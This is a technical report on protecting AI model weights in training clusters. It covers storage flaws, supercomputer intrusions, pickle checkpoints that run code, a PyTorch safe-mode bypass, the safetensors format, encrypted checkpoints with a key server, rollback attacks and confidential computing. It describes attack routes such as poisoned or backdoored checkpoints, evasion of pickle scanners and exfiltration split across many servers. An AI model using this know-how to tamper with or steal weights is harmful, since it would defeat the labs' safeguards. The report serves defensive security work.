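### How much code there is, and what has gone wrong with it

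The Lustre client alone has about 200,000 lines of code, according to Day and Simmons, in *[LSF/MM/BPF TOPIC] Lustre filesystem upstreaming*, a proposal to the Linux developers from around the time of Lustre 2.16. Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026) reports that the whole kernel has more than 43 million lines in that version. The client would add less than half a percent to that, but unlike most kernel code, it is always running on a training host, processes network messages and handles the weights.

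Saving and loading checkpoints requires very little of this code. Much of a distributed file system's complexity comes from letting thousands of machines read and change the same files at once, which requires locks and a way to keep their cached data consistent. One process writes each checkpoint shard once, and other machines rarely or never read it, so a program that can store, fetch and delete files would be enough.

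Lustre is also separate from the standard Linux kernel, so operators have to match its modules to each kernel version. In May 2026, after several serious kernel flaws, the administrator David Cohen asked Lustre's developers for faster releases because its modules wouldn't compile on the kernel of a new Red Hat version. Jones (2026), in *RHEL 9.8 and 10.2 support*, replied that security updates within an already supported Red Hat version should work without any change to Lustre, but Cohen was trying to move to a new version. A lab trying to do the same has to delay the new kernel or do without its storage. The developers plan to submit Lustre for inclusion in the standard kernel in February 2027, which should eventually ease the problem.

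Several kinds of storage software have had serious flaws. EGI SVG's *HIGH risk Ceph client Vulnerability in Linux kernel* (2026), an advisory for European research computing centres, describes a bug in Ceph's kernel client that used memory after releasing it (CVE-2025-68285). The bug could let an attacker gain higher privileges, but it is hard to exploit. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-40362* (2025) lists a separate flaw in the same client's permission checks when one Ceph cluster contains several file systems.

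Running the storage client outside the kernel doesn't prevent mistakes in access control. In 2025 the Ceph project fixed a flaw in its FUSE client that let an ordinary user open up directories owned by root (CVE-2025-52555). That October, MinIO's developers fixed a flaw in the object store that let a restricted account create another without the same restrictions (CVE-2025-62506). Such mistakes can occur in any programming language.

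Lustre has few published flaws, but this is weak evidence that the code is safe, because few people outside its own community study it. Versions before 2.12.3 had several memory errors that a client could trigger on a server by sending malformed messages.

Flaws elsewhere in Linux can matter just as much to a file system that trusts what the host tells it. Copy Fail, the kernel flaw described earlier, let an ordinary user become root. On 30 April 2026, EGI SVG warned of an easy public exploit for it in *CRITICAL risk Linux kernel vulnerability* (2026). EGI SVG reported two more easy routes to root, on 8 and 13 May, and on 15 May it warned of a flaw that let any user read a host's private login keys and password file.

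On a shared cluster with ordinary Lustre settings, someone with a student account and one of these exploits could become root, switch to another user's account and read that user's files. The flaw was in Linux, but it exposed everyone's data because the storage servers trusted the host. According to Sigma2's *Security incident, copy.fail* (2026), Norway's national research systems restricted access as a precaution on the day of the Copy Fail warning, and three supercomputers were patched and running again that evening.

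### Break-ins at supercomputing centres

The best-documented attack on research clusters took place in May 2020 and affected several European countries. Davenport, who led the response at the University of Bath, describes it in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (2026). Bath's Balena cluster had 400 users. The intruders moved between centres with SSH keys, which let people log in without a password. Researchers often had accounts at several centres, and their files listed the other machines they used. An intruder who got into one account could therefore find other machines to try, and could use any private key stored there that wasn't protected by a password.

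One of the British regional centres found that its intruder had gained root access and installed what was probably a tool for altering log files. Bath took Balena offline on 13 May and reopened it on 22 May. Its staff had tried to install a newer version of Linux but had trouble with the file system, which came from another vendor, so they went back to an updated copy of the old version without knowing which flaw the intruders had used. Davenport believes the flaw was a zero-day and wrote in 2026 that people without access to classified information still didn't know what it was.

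The purpose of the attack is also uncertain. TechRadar's *Hackers turn supercomputers into cryptocurrency mining rigs* reported that the security company Cado suspected the attackers had used logins stolen from universities in Canada, China and Poland. Davenport doubted the mining explanation and thought it might be camouflage. Bath found signs that the intruders had made preparations, but no evidence either way on whether they took data. Because an intruder may be able to alter the logs, the lack of evidence for theft is not very reassuring.

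The Citizen's *Cybersecurity breach forces SA's supercomputer offline* describes a more recent case at Lengau, South Africa's main research cluster. The cluster's operator confirmed that an intruder had gained access and that the breach appeared to affect user credentials and authentication keys. It had found no evidence that research data was compromised, but the investigation was ongoing.

A much larger theft may have taken place at the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, China, but nobody has confirmed it. Yee reports in *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers* that an account called FlamingChina offered more than 10 petabytes of data for sale in February 2026. Someone claiming to be the attacker told a security researcher that they got in through a compromised VPN, a service for remote access, and took about six months to copy the data. CNN couldn't verify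 this. Experts who examined samples initially thought they were genuine, but other researchers have since expressed doubts, according to a post on arroznegro.club (2026).

If the claim is true, the data left at an average of about 5 gigabits per second, fast enough to transfer a trillion-parameter model in 16-bit form in less than an hour. The attacker supposedly avoided attention by sending the data to many servers, so an alarm that looks only for large transfers to a single destination would have missed it.

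A lab's training cluster should be much harder to enter than these systems. Balena had 200 student users and received software updates about once a year, and the Tianjin centre serves more than 6,000 clients. But the 2020 attack used one stolen login, an unknown flaw to gain root, and credentials left on the machine, and the same steps would work against any cluster where hosts have broad access to storage.

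### Why opening a checkpoint can run code

Python's standard format for saving objects, pickle, stores a program that rebuilds them. The program's instructions can put values on a stack, look up a function by name and call it with those values. To restore a tensor, for example, the file names a PyTorch function that rebuilds tensors and supplies the tensor's shape and the location of its numbers.

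The checkpoint file specifies which function Python calls to load it, which lets an attacker replace the PyTorch function with one that runs operating-system commands. The attacker can then supply a command that downloads a program or copies the weights. Python runs this command while opening the file, before the training program can examine the result. The rest of the file can contain the original instructions, so a working checkpoint still loads and nobody notices anything wrong.

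PyTorch's ordinary save function uses pickle for the description of a checkpoint and stores the numbers separately. Because loading a pickle can run code, an attacker who can write to storage may be able to take over the training hosts without breaking into them, by changing a checkpoint and waiting for a restart. Thousands of processes then open the file at almost the same time, each with a shard of the model in its memory.

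To reduce this risk, PyTorch added a safe mode, set with weights_only=True, in which the loader accepts only functions and object types from an approved list. PyTorch's documentation described this mode as safe, but Ji'an Zhou found a way around it, as Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* explains. The loader restricted pickle files in this mode, but it also accepted an older format, TorchScript, which stores a model together with its program code. It passed TorchScript files to a different loader without applying the restrictions.

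OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates the flaw at 9.3 out of 10. It affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, and the developers fixed it in version 2.6.0. That version came out in January 2025, about 11 weeks before the flaw became public, so anyone who updated promptly was protected, unlike a lab that had frozen its software for a long run. The rating assumes that an attacker can get someone to open a malicious file. This is easy with public model downloads, but in a closed cluster it requires write access to storage.

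The case shows that a safe mode depends on covering every way a program can open a file. PyTorch's library for distributed checkpoints has had a similar gap. Releases in 2025 still read its index file, .metadata, with ordinary pickle. Every process reads this index during a restart, so an attacker would only have to change one small file, and protecting the large shard files wouldn't help.

Some organisations scan pickle files for suspicious instructions before opening them. In 2025 security researchers found several ways to get malicious files past picklescan, a scanner that Hugging Face uses on its public model site. A scanner has to recognise every dangerous function in every installed Python package, so a determined attacker will probably find one it misses.

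### A file that can contain only data

Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to avoid the problem. A safetensors file contains no instructions to run. Its first eight bytes give the length of a header, which lists each tensor's name, number type, shape, and start and end positions. The rest of the file is the tensors' numbers.

A loader can check this with arithmetic. Suppose the header lists a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns of 16-bit numbers. The matrix must take up 4,096 × 4,096 × 2 = 33,554,432 bytes, so the loader rejects the file if the start and end positions are not exactly that far apart. It also limits the header to 100 MB and rejects gaps between tensors, which could hide another kind of file.

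The official loader is a small program in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. In 2023 Hugging Face and two other AI organisations paid the security company Trail of Bits to examine it. The company found no flaw that would let a file run code, but it did find missing checks, which the developers added. A small team can thoroughly review a loader of this size, but could not realistically review all the Python functions that a pickle might call.

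A lab can also use safetensors for a full training state. The master weights and Adam's running averages are tensors, and the step number and other settings can be stored as plain text. The lab also has to remove the loader's ability to open pickle files, or an attacker can replace a safetensors file with a pickle. It has to stop the loader from running Python code stored beside the weights, too. Some public models come with their own code, and a safe format for the weights doesn't protect software that runs that code automatically.

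Safetensors can't detect altered weights. An attacker with write access could damage the weights to sabotage the run, or replace them with a version trained to behave badly in certain situations. The file would still have the correct structure and load normally.

To catch this, the training hosts can compute a hash, a short fingerprint, of each shard when they save it and send it to a machine that the storage administrators can't change. Before loading the files, the hosts hash them again and compare the results with the stored hashes. Each process in the example run would check only its own 2.2 GB, which takes a few seconds. The check has to come before any other software reads the files, including the index. Evaluation machines and rollout workers, which open stored weights more often than the training hosts do, need the same check.

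## What does encrypting checkpoints protect, and where must the keys be?

If the training hosts encrypt each checkpoint and the storage system never gets the keys, an intruder on the storage servers can't read the model, though the weights on the hosts stay exposed.

Encrypting checkpoints at a later point protects much less. RAND's list of security controls for model weights includes encrypting them in storage and in transit, and using hardware-based encryption for stored weights. A lab could implement all of these with encrypted network connections and self-encrypting drives, and its storage administrators could still open every checkpoint.

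### Five places to encrypt

| Where encryption happens | Who can still read the weights | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Disk | Storage servers, their administrators, and any account with permission to read the file | Theft or careless disposal of a drive |
| Storage server | The encrypting server, its administrators, and any account with permission to read the file | The above, plus intruders on machines behind the encrypting server |
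| File-system client | The training host's kernel, root on that host, and other users there if file permissions allow it | The above, plus intruders and dishonest staff at the storage servers and the archive |
| Training program | The training program, the host's kernel and root | The above, plus a flawed storage client that runs as a separate ordinary program |
| Accelerator | The accelerator, its firmware, and host software that controls it | The above, plus programs that can read host memory but can't use the accelerator |

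In every row, anyone who can get the key and a copy of the file can read the weights too.

Disk encryption protects the data on drives that leave the building. While a drive is running, the server reads unencrypted data from it, so an intruder on the server can too. Software encryption on the server can also be slow. When the Ceph project tested LUKS, the standard disk encryption on Linux, random 4 MB writes fell to 55 percent of their normal speed, or 69 percent with a different setting. Reads hardly slowed down.

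A storage service can instead encrypt each file as it arrives, using keys from a separate key service, as cloud object stores commonly do. But the service decrypts a file for any account with permission to read it, so someone who steals that account's login can still read the file.

Lustre can encrypt files in its client, so readable data never leaves the training host. Buisson (2023), in *Lustre Client Encryption*, measured a modest slowdown of 5 to 10 percent for large writes and less than 10 percent for reads. But the feature only partly suits checkpoints. According to its documentation (Buisson, 2020, *lustre*), the page cache holds the readable contents, and programs can't bypass it with O_DIRECT, the setting that otherwise avoids such copies and speeds up saving.

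Lustre's method also doesn't detect tampering, because it adds no authentication tag to the blocks it encrypts. If someone on a storage server changes one byte, the 16-byte block containing it, which holds eight 16-bit weights, decrypts to random numbers, and the file still opens normally.

IBM's file system for large clusters also gives keys to the machines that use the files. IBM's *Encryption* warns that this doesn't protect against a malicious cluster administrator, who can presumably become root on one of those machines.

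If the training program encrypts checkpoints before handing them to a storage client that runs as a separate program, the client receives only data it can't read. With Lustre, encryption would remove the servers from the trusted code base but not the client, which runs in the kernel and could read the training program's memory directly. A storage library loaded into the training program could also read that memory, so a lab that uses object storage should upload checkpoints from a separate process.

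Encryption on the accelerator would keep readable weights out of host memory as well. *Ascend-CC* (2024) describes a related method for a Huawei accelerator, whose built-in processor cores decrypt a model after it arrives. GPUs are fast enough to encrypt checkpoints. *A High-Throughput AES-GCM Implementation on GPUs for Secure, Policy-Based Access* (2026) cites about 878 gigabits per second for unauthenticated encryption on consumer hardware, and finds that authentication makes encryption 1.7 to 4.9 times slower. Even with the largest slowdown, an accelerator could encrypt a 2.8 GB shard in about an eighth of a second.

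It is hard to get the key to the accelerator securely, because the host's driver controls the accelerator. An intruder who controls the host could normally read the key on its way in, or copy the weights. Until a lab has hardware isolation that prevents this, the training program is the best place to encrypt.

### A design for the training program

The design below combines standard methods and fits the way training runs already save checkpoints. One process in the run coordinates each save. A key server outside both the training cluster and the storage system holds the master key.

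1. The coordinator creates a random 256-bit data key for this checkpoint only. From it, the coordinator calculates a different key for each shard and sends each host the key for its own shard.
2. Each host copies its shard to host memory, divides it into chunks of 64 MiB and encrypts them with AES-GCM. This widely used method also produces a 16-byte tag for each chunk, which reveals any later change.
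3. Every chunk gets its own nonce, a number that the method combines with the key. The chunk's position in the shard can serve as its nonce.
4. The host includes the name of the run and the numbers of the save, the shard and the chunk in the calculation of each tag. It uploads the chunks and sends the coordinator a hash of all its tags.
5. The coordinator encrypts the data key with the master key's public half. Engineers call this wrapping, and only the private half, which never leaves the key server, can undo it.
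6. The coordinator writes an index with the training step, the save number, the size and hash of every shard, and the wrapped data key. The key server signs the index and records it as the newest.
7. The machines in the run erase the data key and the shard keys.

To restore the run, the coordinator sends the index to the key server, which checks the signature and the save number, unwraps the data key and returns it. Each host then checks the tag of every chunk before using the contents.

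Since saving requires only the public half of the master key, a host can write checkpoints that it can't open later. An intruder who later takes control of the host can't decrypt its earlier checkpoints, even with full copies of them. Stoyanov, Reber and colleagues used the same kind of wrapping in CRIUsec, their system for saving the state of running containers (*Towards Efficient End-to-End Encryption for Container Checkpointing Systems*, 2024). A government could store the encrypted files until a quantum computer can break today's common public-key methods, so a lab should choose a method designed to resist quantum computers.

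The separate shard keys limit how much of the checkpoint an intruder can decrypt after breaking into one host. If all the hosts had the same key, an intruder with access to the storage system could decrypt the whole checkpoint by breaking into any one of them during a save.

A nonce must never repeat under the same key. AES-GCM computes a stream of random-looking bits from the key and nonce and XORs it with the data. If a host used the same key and nonce for two checkpoints, an attacker could XOR the two encrypted files to cancel out the stream, leaving the bitwise difference between two sets of weights. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that a single reuse could let attackers infer the secret key. In AES-GCM, the key at risk is the one used to compute the authentication tags, and an attacker who has it can forge chunks. Creating a new data key for every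 save avoids the problem, as long as a host also gets a new key when it retries a failed save, because its data may have changed.

If a host encrypts its shard in chunks, it can check each chunk as it arrives. It could instead encrypt the whole shard in one call, since the documentation of the software library *cryptography-rs 0.6.2* gives a limit of 68.7 GB per call, but it would then have to read the entire shard before it could check the tag.

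Tags on separate chunks don't protect the order of the chunks. Tensorizer, CoreWeave's library for loading models quickly, encrypts weights in chunks of up to 2 MiB. According to tensorizer's *Tensor Encryption*, the library doesn't authenticate the tensors' names and shapes or protect against someone reordering the chunks or cutting some off. An intruder could therefore swap two chunks, and each would still pass its own check. In the design above, a swapped chunk fails its check because its number is part of the tag, and the index reveals missing chunks.

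The signature is necessary because the public half of the master key isn't secret. An attacker in the storage system could make up a data key, encrypt a sabotaged model with it and wrap the key correctly. Every tag would match, so only the missing signature would reveal the fake.

The key server should return the data key for one checkpoint and keep the master key. Some systems hand out the master key instead. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model format in which the program that loads a file receives the master key after passing the required checks. IBM's *Preparation for encryption* also describes a server that gives master keys to its clients. This is convenient if a machine opens many files, but an intruder on that machine could then open everything the master key protects.

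A lab also has to decide when the key server may release a key. If the run recovers from its replicas, restores from checkpoints are rare enough for two people to approve each one. The server can also require attestation of the requesting machine before releasing the key, as in NVIDIA FLARE's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing*.

Some training software already has part of what this design needs. PyTorch's checkpoint library lets users insert a function that transforms the data on its way to storage and back. PyTorch's developers and IBM used it for compression, and a lab could use it for encryption but would have to add the signed index itself. MindSpore's *Model Encryption Protection* describes that framework's built-in checkpoint encryption, for which users put the key in the checkpoint settings. If those settings are in a file on the same shared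 storage as the checkpoints, an intruder who can read that storage also gets the key.

### Old checkpoints with valid signatures

Suppose an intruder controls the storage servers in the sixth week of a run, and a power cut forces a complete restart. The intruder can't alter the latest checkpoint without detection, but can hide it and supply one from the second week under the same name. The older checkpoint's index has a genuine signature, its shards are intact, and the key server can unwrap its data key. If nobody notices, the run loses four weeks of training.

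Engineers would probably notice a jump of four weeks, because the step number would be wrong. They might miss a jump of a few hours, or a checkpoint from a branch that the lab had abandoned because its weights were damaged. The model could also lose a recent correction to its behaviour.

To prevent this, each save gets a higher number than the last, and the key server stores the highest. The server unwraps the key for an older checkpoint only if two people approve. Using the step number wouldn't work, because steps repeat when someone deliberately returns a run to an earlier state.

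*MammothDP* (2026) uses a related method for training decision trees on private data in protected hardware, whose state is on an ordinary disk. The state includes a privacy budget, which limits how much the results may reveal about the data. Someone who could restore an old copy might spend the same budget twice. The system therefore records the history of its inputs in a hash chain, in which each new hash covers the previous one:

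h(n) = hash(h(n−1), input(n))

For checkpoints, input(n) would be the index of save n. Changing an earlier index changes every later hash, so one 32-byte value is enough to check the whole history. But a chain cut off in the second week is still consistent, so the lab has to keep the newest value where the storage system can't change it.

The key server is a good place to store this value, but if the server fails and its operators restore it from yesterday's backup, it won't have today's save number. The operators should get the current number from the training hosts before they allow any checkpoint restores.

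### What encryption costs

Suppose 625 hosts write a 14 TB checkpoint, so that each has 22.4 GB to encrypt. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that one core of a current Intel server processor encrypts up to about 13.9 GB per second with AES-GCM. The time per host is:

22.4 GB / 13.9 GB per second = 1.6 seconds

All the hosts work at the same time, so this is also the time for the whole checkpoint. Other measurements give similar results:

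| Measured system | Encryption speed | Time for 22.4 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, one core | 13.9 GB/s | 1.6 seconds |
| Zhu and colleagues, one large tensor | 6.8 GB/s | 3.3 seconds |
| Tensorizer, about 26 cores and a different cipher | 33 GB/s | 0.7 seconds |

These times are short compared with the save itself. In the 800-billion-parameter run from the VAST survey, a checkpoint took 3.6 minutes to write, and 1.6 seconds of encryption is less than 1 percent of that. It is 9 percent of the fastest save in the 2026 MLPerf tests, which took 17.74 seconds. Training can continue during the encryption, and the hosts can upload finished chunks while they encrypt the next ones, so the run would barely slow down.

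Encryption speed depends on processor instructions for AES. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) measured encrypted traffic between a processor and its accelerators at 40.4 GB per second, which fell to 5.5 GB per second when the researchers switched those instructions off. A lab should check that its encryption library uses these instructions.

Published tests of encrypted model files show much larger slowdowns. Saving a model with PyTorch took about 62 percent longer in Zhu and colleagues' encrypted format than without encryption. But for a 300 MiB tensor, copying the data in memory caused 78 percent of the extra time and encryption caused 22 percent. The program made a second copy of each tensor before encrypting it, which also raised peak memory use by half.

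The comparison also leaves out most of the time for writing to disk. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, takes up about 65 GB and took 77 seconds to save unencrypted. That is about 850 MB per second, several times faster than the test's ordinary hard disk can write, so much of the data was probably still in the operating system's cache when the timer stopped. Including the full disk write would have made both the encrypted and unencrypted saves take longer, so the relative slowdown from encryption would have been smaller.

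A training program can avoid the second copy by having the host encrypt the shard in place, overwriting the readable data. Asynchronous saving has already put the shard in a buffer in host memory. Encrypting it there also improves security, because a pinned buffer then holds only unreadable bytes until the next save. If the lab wants to restart crashed programs from this buffer, it has to keep the shard key somewhere, for instance in a separate process on the host.

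The compression tests by PyTorch and IBM suggest that extra processing doesn't have to slow down saving by much. Compressing the checkpoint of an eight-billion-parameter model made saving 57 percent slower with one thread per process but only 8 percent slower with eight.

Stoyanov and colleagues also found that CRIUsec, which builds encryption into the saving program, was on average 1.57 times as fast for containers with a lot of memory as existing tools that encrypt the files after the save. It adds about 2,000 lines of C to the trusted code base, which is small compared with the storage software it can replace there.

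An older system, *Plinius* (2021), kept an encrypted copy of a small model in persistent memory, which was faster than saving it to a solid-state drive. None of these tests involved a cluster of hundreds of hosts. Encryption should scale well because each host works only on its own data. The key server and the coordinator are more likely to cause delays, but they handle only a few megabytes per save.

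### Work that becomes harder

A run that restarts on a different number of hosts, say 700 instead of 625, has to divide its state differently, so a host may need parts of several old shards and the keys to each. Chunks help because the host can download and decrypt only those it needs. Some labs use a separate program to rearrange checkpoints in advance, but the machine running it would then need the keys and belong to the trusted code base. It is safer to let the training hosts rearrange the data as they load it.

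Storage systems can save space by compressing files or by storing identical blocks only once (deduplication). Neither works on well-encrypted data, because it looks random and the same block looks different under every key, so compression has to come before encryption. In the PyTorch tests, compression reduced the checkpoints of two IBM models by 22 percent. Losing deduplication matters little for full training states, since nearly all the 32-bit numbers change between saves. For frequent copies of 16-bit weights during reinforcement learning, a lab can compute the changes first and encrypt only those.

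CRIUsec can still deduplicate encrypted memory because it encrypts each page separately and keeps its size the same. For checkpoints, the space saved by deduplication hardly justifies a more complicated encryption scheme.

Administrators can't open an encrypted file to find out what it is or whether it is damaged. Zhu and colleagues therefore leave the header readable, so that existing tools can list the tensors' names and shapes. That is sensible for distributing a model, but in a training cluster an intruder could use the header to learn the model's architecture. A lab can encrypt the names and shapes too, and leave readable only what the storage system needs to find the files. An intruder could still estimate the number of parameters from the total size, and work out how often the run saves from the timestamps.

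Encryption by the file system can also make backups harder. In 2023, Lustre's developers were still working on a way to back up encrypted files without the key. Buisson wanted administrators to be able to do this without asking users for their keys or making readable copies. If the training program encrypts the files instead, the storage system can back them up without the key, like any other files.

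When checkpoints are encrypted, other teams need keys to evaluate them. The key server can give an evaluation machine the data key for one checkpoint and record who asked for it, so the lab has a complete list of the machines that have opened each checkpoint. Those machines then hold readable weights and need the same protection as the training hosts. Withdrawing access later doesn't delete copies that have already been decrypted.

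Backups in peer memory can use the same encryption. If a host encrypts the shards it copies to a neighbour and the neighbour doesn't have the key, an intruder on the neighbour can't read them. But the key has to survive the failure of the host that made the backup, so the key server or a third host must keep it. With a failure every 18 minutes, replacement hosts would have to get the key without human approval, and an intruder who could pose as one would get it too.

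### Losing keys by accident and on purpose

If a lab loses its master key, it loses every checkpoint that key protects. IBM's *Securing data*, part of a storage manual, requires access to at least two external key servers. It also warns of a permanent "encryption deadlock", which can happen when a key server's own data is on the encrypted storage. After a power cut, the storage and the key server each need the other to be running before they can start.

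The remedy is to run key servers at two sites on their own disks and keep an offline backup of the master key. The lab can split the backup so that restoring it takes, for example, any three of five people.

If the lab loses the master key during a run, the replicas still have the current weights, so it can create a new master key and save a fresh checkpoint within minutes. It loses the old checkpoints, but it would lose the run only if the whole cluster also failed before the next save. After training ends and the accelerators move to other work, the stored copy may be the only one left, so losing the key then could mean losing the weights.

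Destroying the key is a quick way to delete an encrypted checkpoint. IBM calls this secure deletion and notes that once the master key is gone from the key server, nobody can effectively retrieve the data. The lab doesn't have to find every snapshot, old version, archived copy and leftover disk block, because all of them become unreadable at once. Any encrypted copy that a thief has already taken also becomes unreadable, unless the thief has the key too.

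Deleting a single checkpoint takes more planning. In the design above, the index contains the wrapped data key and is in the same storage system as the shards. If an administrator deletes the index but a snapshot of it survives, the key server can still unwrap the key, so any surviving copies of the shards can still be decrypted.

A lab can solve this by creating a new master key every day. Destroying Monday's key a week later makes all 43 of Monday's checkpoints unreadable, even if copies of their indexes remain. If the lab wants to keep one of those checkpoints, the key server must unwrap its data key and wrap it again with a long-term key before the lab destroys Monday's key. This produces a new index that differs from the old one by a few bytes, and the 14 TB of encrypted shards don't change.

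The lab also has to destroy every backup of the key, including offline ones, which conflicts with the need to guard against accidental loss. A lab can reasonably keep several backups of the long-term key and none of the daily keys, because the worst outcome is losing a week of checkpoints while the run continues. The lab has to deal with keys in the memory of training hosts too. Buisson warns that Linux can wipe its own copy of a master key but not copies that other programs have made.

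### What the training host can still give away

On the training host, the weights are always readable, and the shard key is present during every save. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that even with NVIDIA's confidential computing on, the weights in accelerator memory are unencrypted, and access controls keep other programs out. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, therefore treats protecting data in use as a separate task from encrypting it in storage and on the network.

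If the training program encrypts checkpoints, the storage servers, the archive, their backups and the people who run them can no longer expose the weights. This protects 70 of the 100 copies in the inventory, those in shared storage and the archive. The host's operating system and the scheduler that can start programs on the host could still expose the weights, and the key server adds a new risk. A key server can be a small, single-purpose machine with very few users, so it should be much easier to secure than a storage system with dozens of servers.

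Encryption can also make an intruder's job on the training hosts easier in one respect. Without an accomplice in the storage system, an intruder has to move at least 0.5 TB out of the training cluster to steal the model, and a slow outside connection would delay that. But an intruder who has already copied the encrypted checkpoint from storage needs only the 32-byte data key, which fits in a single network packet, so no limit on outgoing data will stop the theft.

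The coordinator is the obvious target because it is the only machine in the run that has the whole data key. A lab can remove this weak point by having each host create its own random key and wrap it separately. The index then contains 625 wrapped keys instead of one, less than a megabyte in total, and an attacker has to break into every host that writes a shard. A restore has the same weak point unless the key server sends each host only the keys it needs. The storage system's outside connection still needs strict limits, even though everything stored there is encrypted, because the keys are useless to an attacker who never gets the 14 TB out.

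## Can hardware isolation take the scheduler and the host out of the trusted code?

Hardware isolation can keep the scheduler and the host's operating system from reading the weights if the attacker gets in through software. It can't keep them from interrupting the run, and someone who can physically open a server may be able to defeat it. To use it, the lab has to trust chip firmware and a service that hands out keys.

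### How the isolation works

In confidential computing, the training program runs in a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with a key that no software on the host can get. The host can still start and stop the virtual machine, but it can read only encrypted data from the memory. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

The accelerator needs protection too. NVIDIA's H100 and later data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that blocks the host from the accelerator's memory. The weights remain unencrypted in that memory, which sits in the same package as the chip. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat the memory as safe from outside tampering.

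An attacker could tap the connection that carries data to the accelerator, and the accelerator can't read the virtual machine's private memory directly. The accelerator's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, therefore encrypts the data and puts it in a shared area of memory called a bounce buffer. The accelerator copies the data from there and decrypts it. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, the generation after the H100, can also encrypt traffic between accelerators in a server.

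Encrypted memory doesn't protect data from a malicious program running inside it. Attestation lets another machine check what software a virtual machine started with before sending it any secrets. The hardware records a hash of that software and signs it with a key built into the chip, and the manufacturer's certificate shows that the key belongs to a genuine processor. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, stresses that the attestation report has to cover the code as well as the chip, because a tampered program on genuine hardware could send the data to an attacker.

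### One job start, step by step

The open-source project Confidential Containers applies hardware isolation to Kubernetes. It runs each pod in its own small virtual machine and treats everything outside that machine as untrusted, including the kubelet and the control plane.

Suppose a host has to load its part of an encrypted checkpoint and join a run. Confidential Containers' *Design Overview* and NVIDIA's reference design for the same software suggest this sequence:

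1. Before the run, the lab signs the container image that holds the training program. It also gives the key service a list of approved measurements, the hashes it expects to see.
2. Kubernetes chooses a host. The kubelet and the container runtime there start a virtual machine and attach all the host's accelerators to it.
3. The hardware measures the virtual machine's firmware, kernel, kernel start-up options and root file system.
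4. The driver in the virtual machine sets up an encrypted session with each accelerator.
5. The virtual machine downloads the container image itself and checks the lab's signature. In ordinary Kubernetes the host does the downloading, so it could copy or change the image.
6. The training program requests the checkpoint key. A helper program in the virtual machine contacts the key service and receives a challenge, which it has to answer with fresh reports from the processor and the accelerators.
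7. The key service compares the reports with its list. If they match, it sends the key in encrypted form, so the host can pass it along but can't read it.
8. The training program downloads its encrypted shards, decrypts them in protected memory and sends them to the accelerators through the bounce buffer.

The hardware's measurement usually doesn't include the container, so only the signature check in step 5 verifies the training program. If the lab leaves out that check, Kubernetes can supply any program and the attestation report will still look normal.

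Replicas can use the same check when they send weights directly to a replacement host. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a system in which a machine gets the certificate it needs for connections inside the cluster only after passing attestation. A healthy replica could then refuse to send shards to a spare with altered software. The check is automatic, so replacements don't have to wait for a person.

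### What the scheduler can still do

With isolation, an attacker who controls the scheduler has these options:

| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Refuse to start the job, delay it or delete it | Works |
| Put the job on a different host | Works, if the key service accepts that host |
| Start another program as root on the training host | Works, but the program sees only encrypted memory |
| Start a fake training program | Works, but the key service refuses the key |
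| Run a command inside the training pod | Fails, if the lab's policy forbids it |
| Change the job's settings or attach another storage volume | May work, if the training program relies on them |

The policy in the fifth row lists the permitted requests, and a small agent inside the virtual machine enforces it. This blocks the route described earlier, in which a monitoring permission lets its holder run commands in every pod. It also stops engineers from opening a command line in a running job to see what has gone wrong.

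The training program's settings need the most care. Kubernetes normally passes them as environment variables, and NVIDIA warns that attackers can still manipulate these. If a setting controls where checkpoints go or whether they are encrypted, an attacker could change it to make the training program export the weights. The lab should put such settings in the signed image or have the key service deliver them.

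A hostile scheduler could also start an old version of the training program that has a flaw the lab has since fixed. Because the old version's signature is genuine, the key service will accept it unless someone has removed that version from the approved list.

Confidential Containers guarantees little about where, when or in what order jobs run. Stopping or delaying a job does not reveal the weights. Placement is a greater concern for theft, because the job may run on hardware that the attacker may have tampered with.

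Slurm's node daemon could start a confidential virtual machine in much the same way, but the lab would have to build the parts that Confidential Containers supplies for Kubernetes.

### What a lab has to trust instead

| Still trusted | Why it could expose the weights |
|---|---|
| Processor and its firmware | Encrypts the memory and signs the reports |
| Accelerator and its firmware | Holds the readable weights |
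| Guest operating system and accelerator driver | Can read everything in the virtual machine |
| Training program and its libraries | Handle the weights and could send them anywhere |
| Key service and its administrators | Decide which software gets the keys |
| People with physical access to the hosts | Could attack the memory or replace parts |

Hardware isolation removes the host's kernel from the trusted code base, along with the monitoring tools, the kubelet and any storage client on the host. Linux is still trusted, because another Linux kernel runs inside the virtual machine. That kernel can be much smaller, since it serves one program on known hardware. The accelerator driver also remains trusted because it now runs inside the virtual machine.

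The guest kernel also faces attacks that an ordinary kernel doesn't. ANSSI points out that Linux drivers normally trust the hardware, but a hostile host can send a confidential virtual machine false device data or unexpected interrupts. Researchers have used such interrupts to change how programs inside the virtual machine behave. A hostile host can also watch timing and memory-access patterns for clues about the data inside, and the chip makers don't claim to prevent all such leaks. These leaks are slow, so they mainly threaten keys rather than weights, as with the PwnEscape flaw.

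Outsiders can inspect only some of the new trusted code. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), the kernel part of the driver is the only open-source component of NVIDIA's system. The researchers had to piece together the rest from scattered documents and experiments, and for some parts they could offer only informed guesses. A lab can review Slurm's source code but not the accelerator's firmware. However, the lab already depends on that firmware without confidential mode, so the mode doesn't add a new firmware supplier.

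The key service is a small program, but the lab still has to trust it and the people who run it. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists threats that confidential computing doesn't protect against, including a compromised key-release administrator, a malicious program image and flaws in the program. Someone who adds the hash of a malicious program to the approved list can use that program to copy the weights, and every check will still pass. The lab should therefore deny the cluster's administrators access to the key service and require two people to approve each change to the list.

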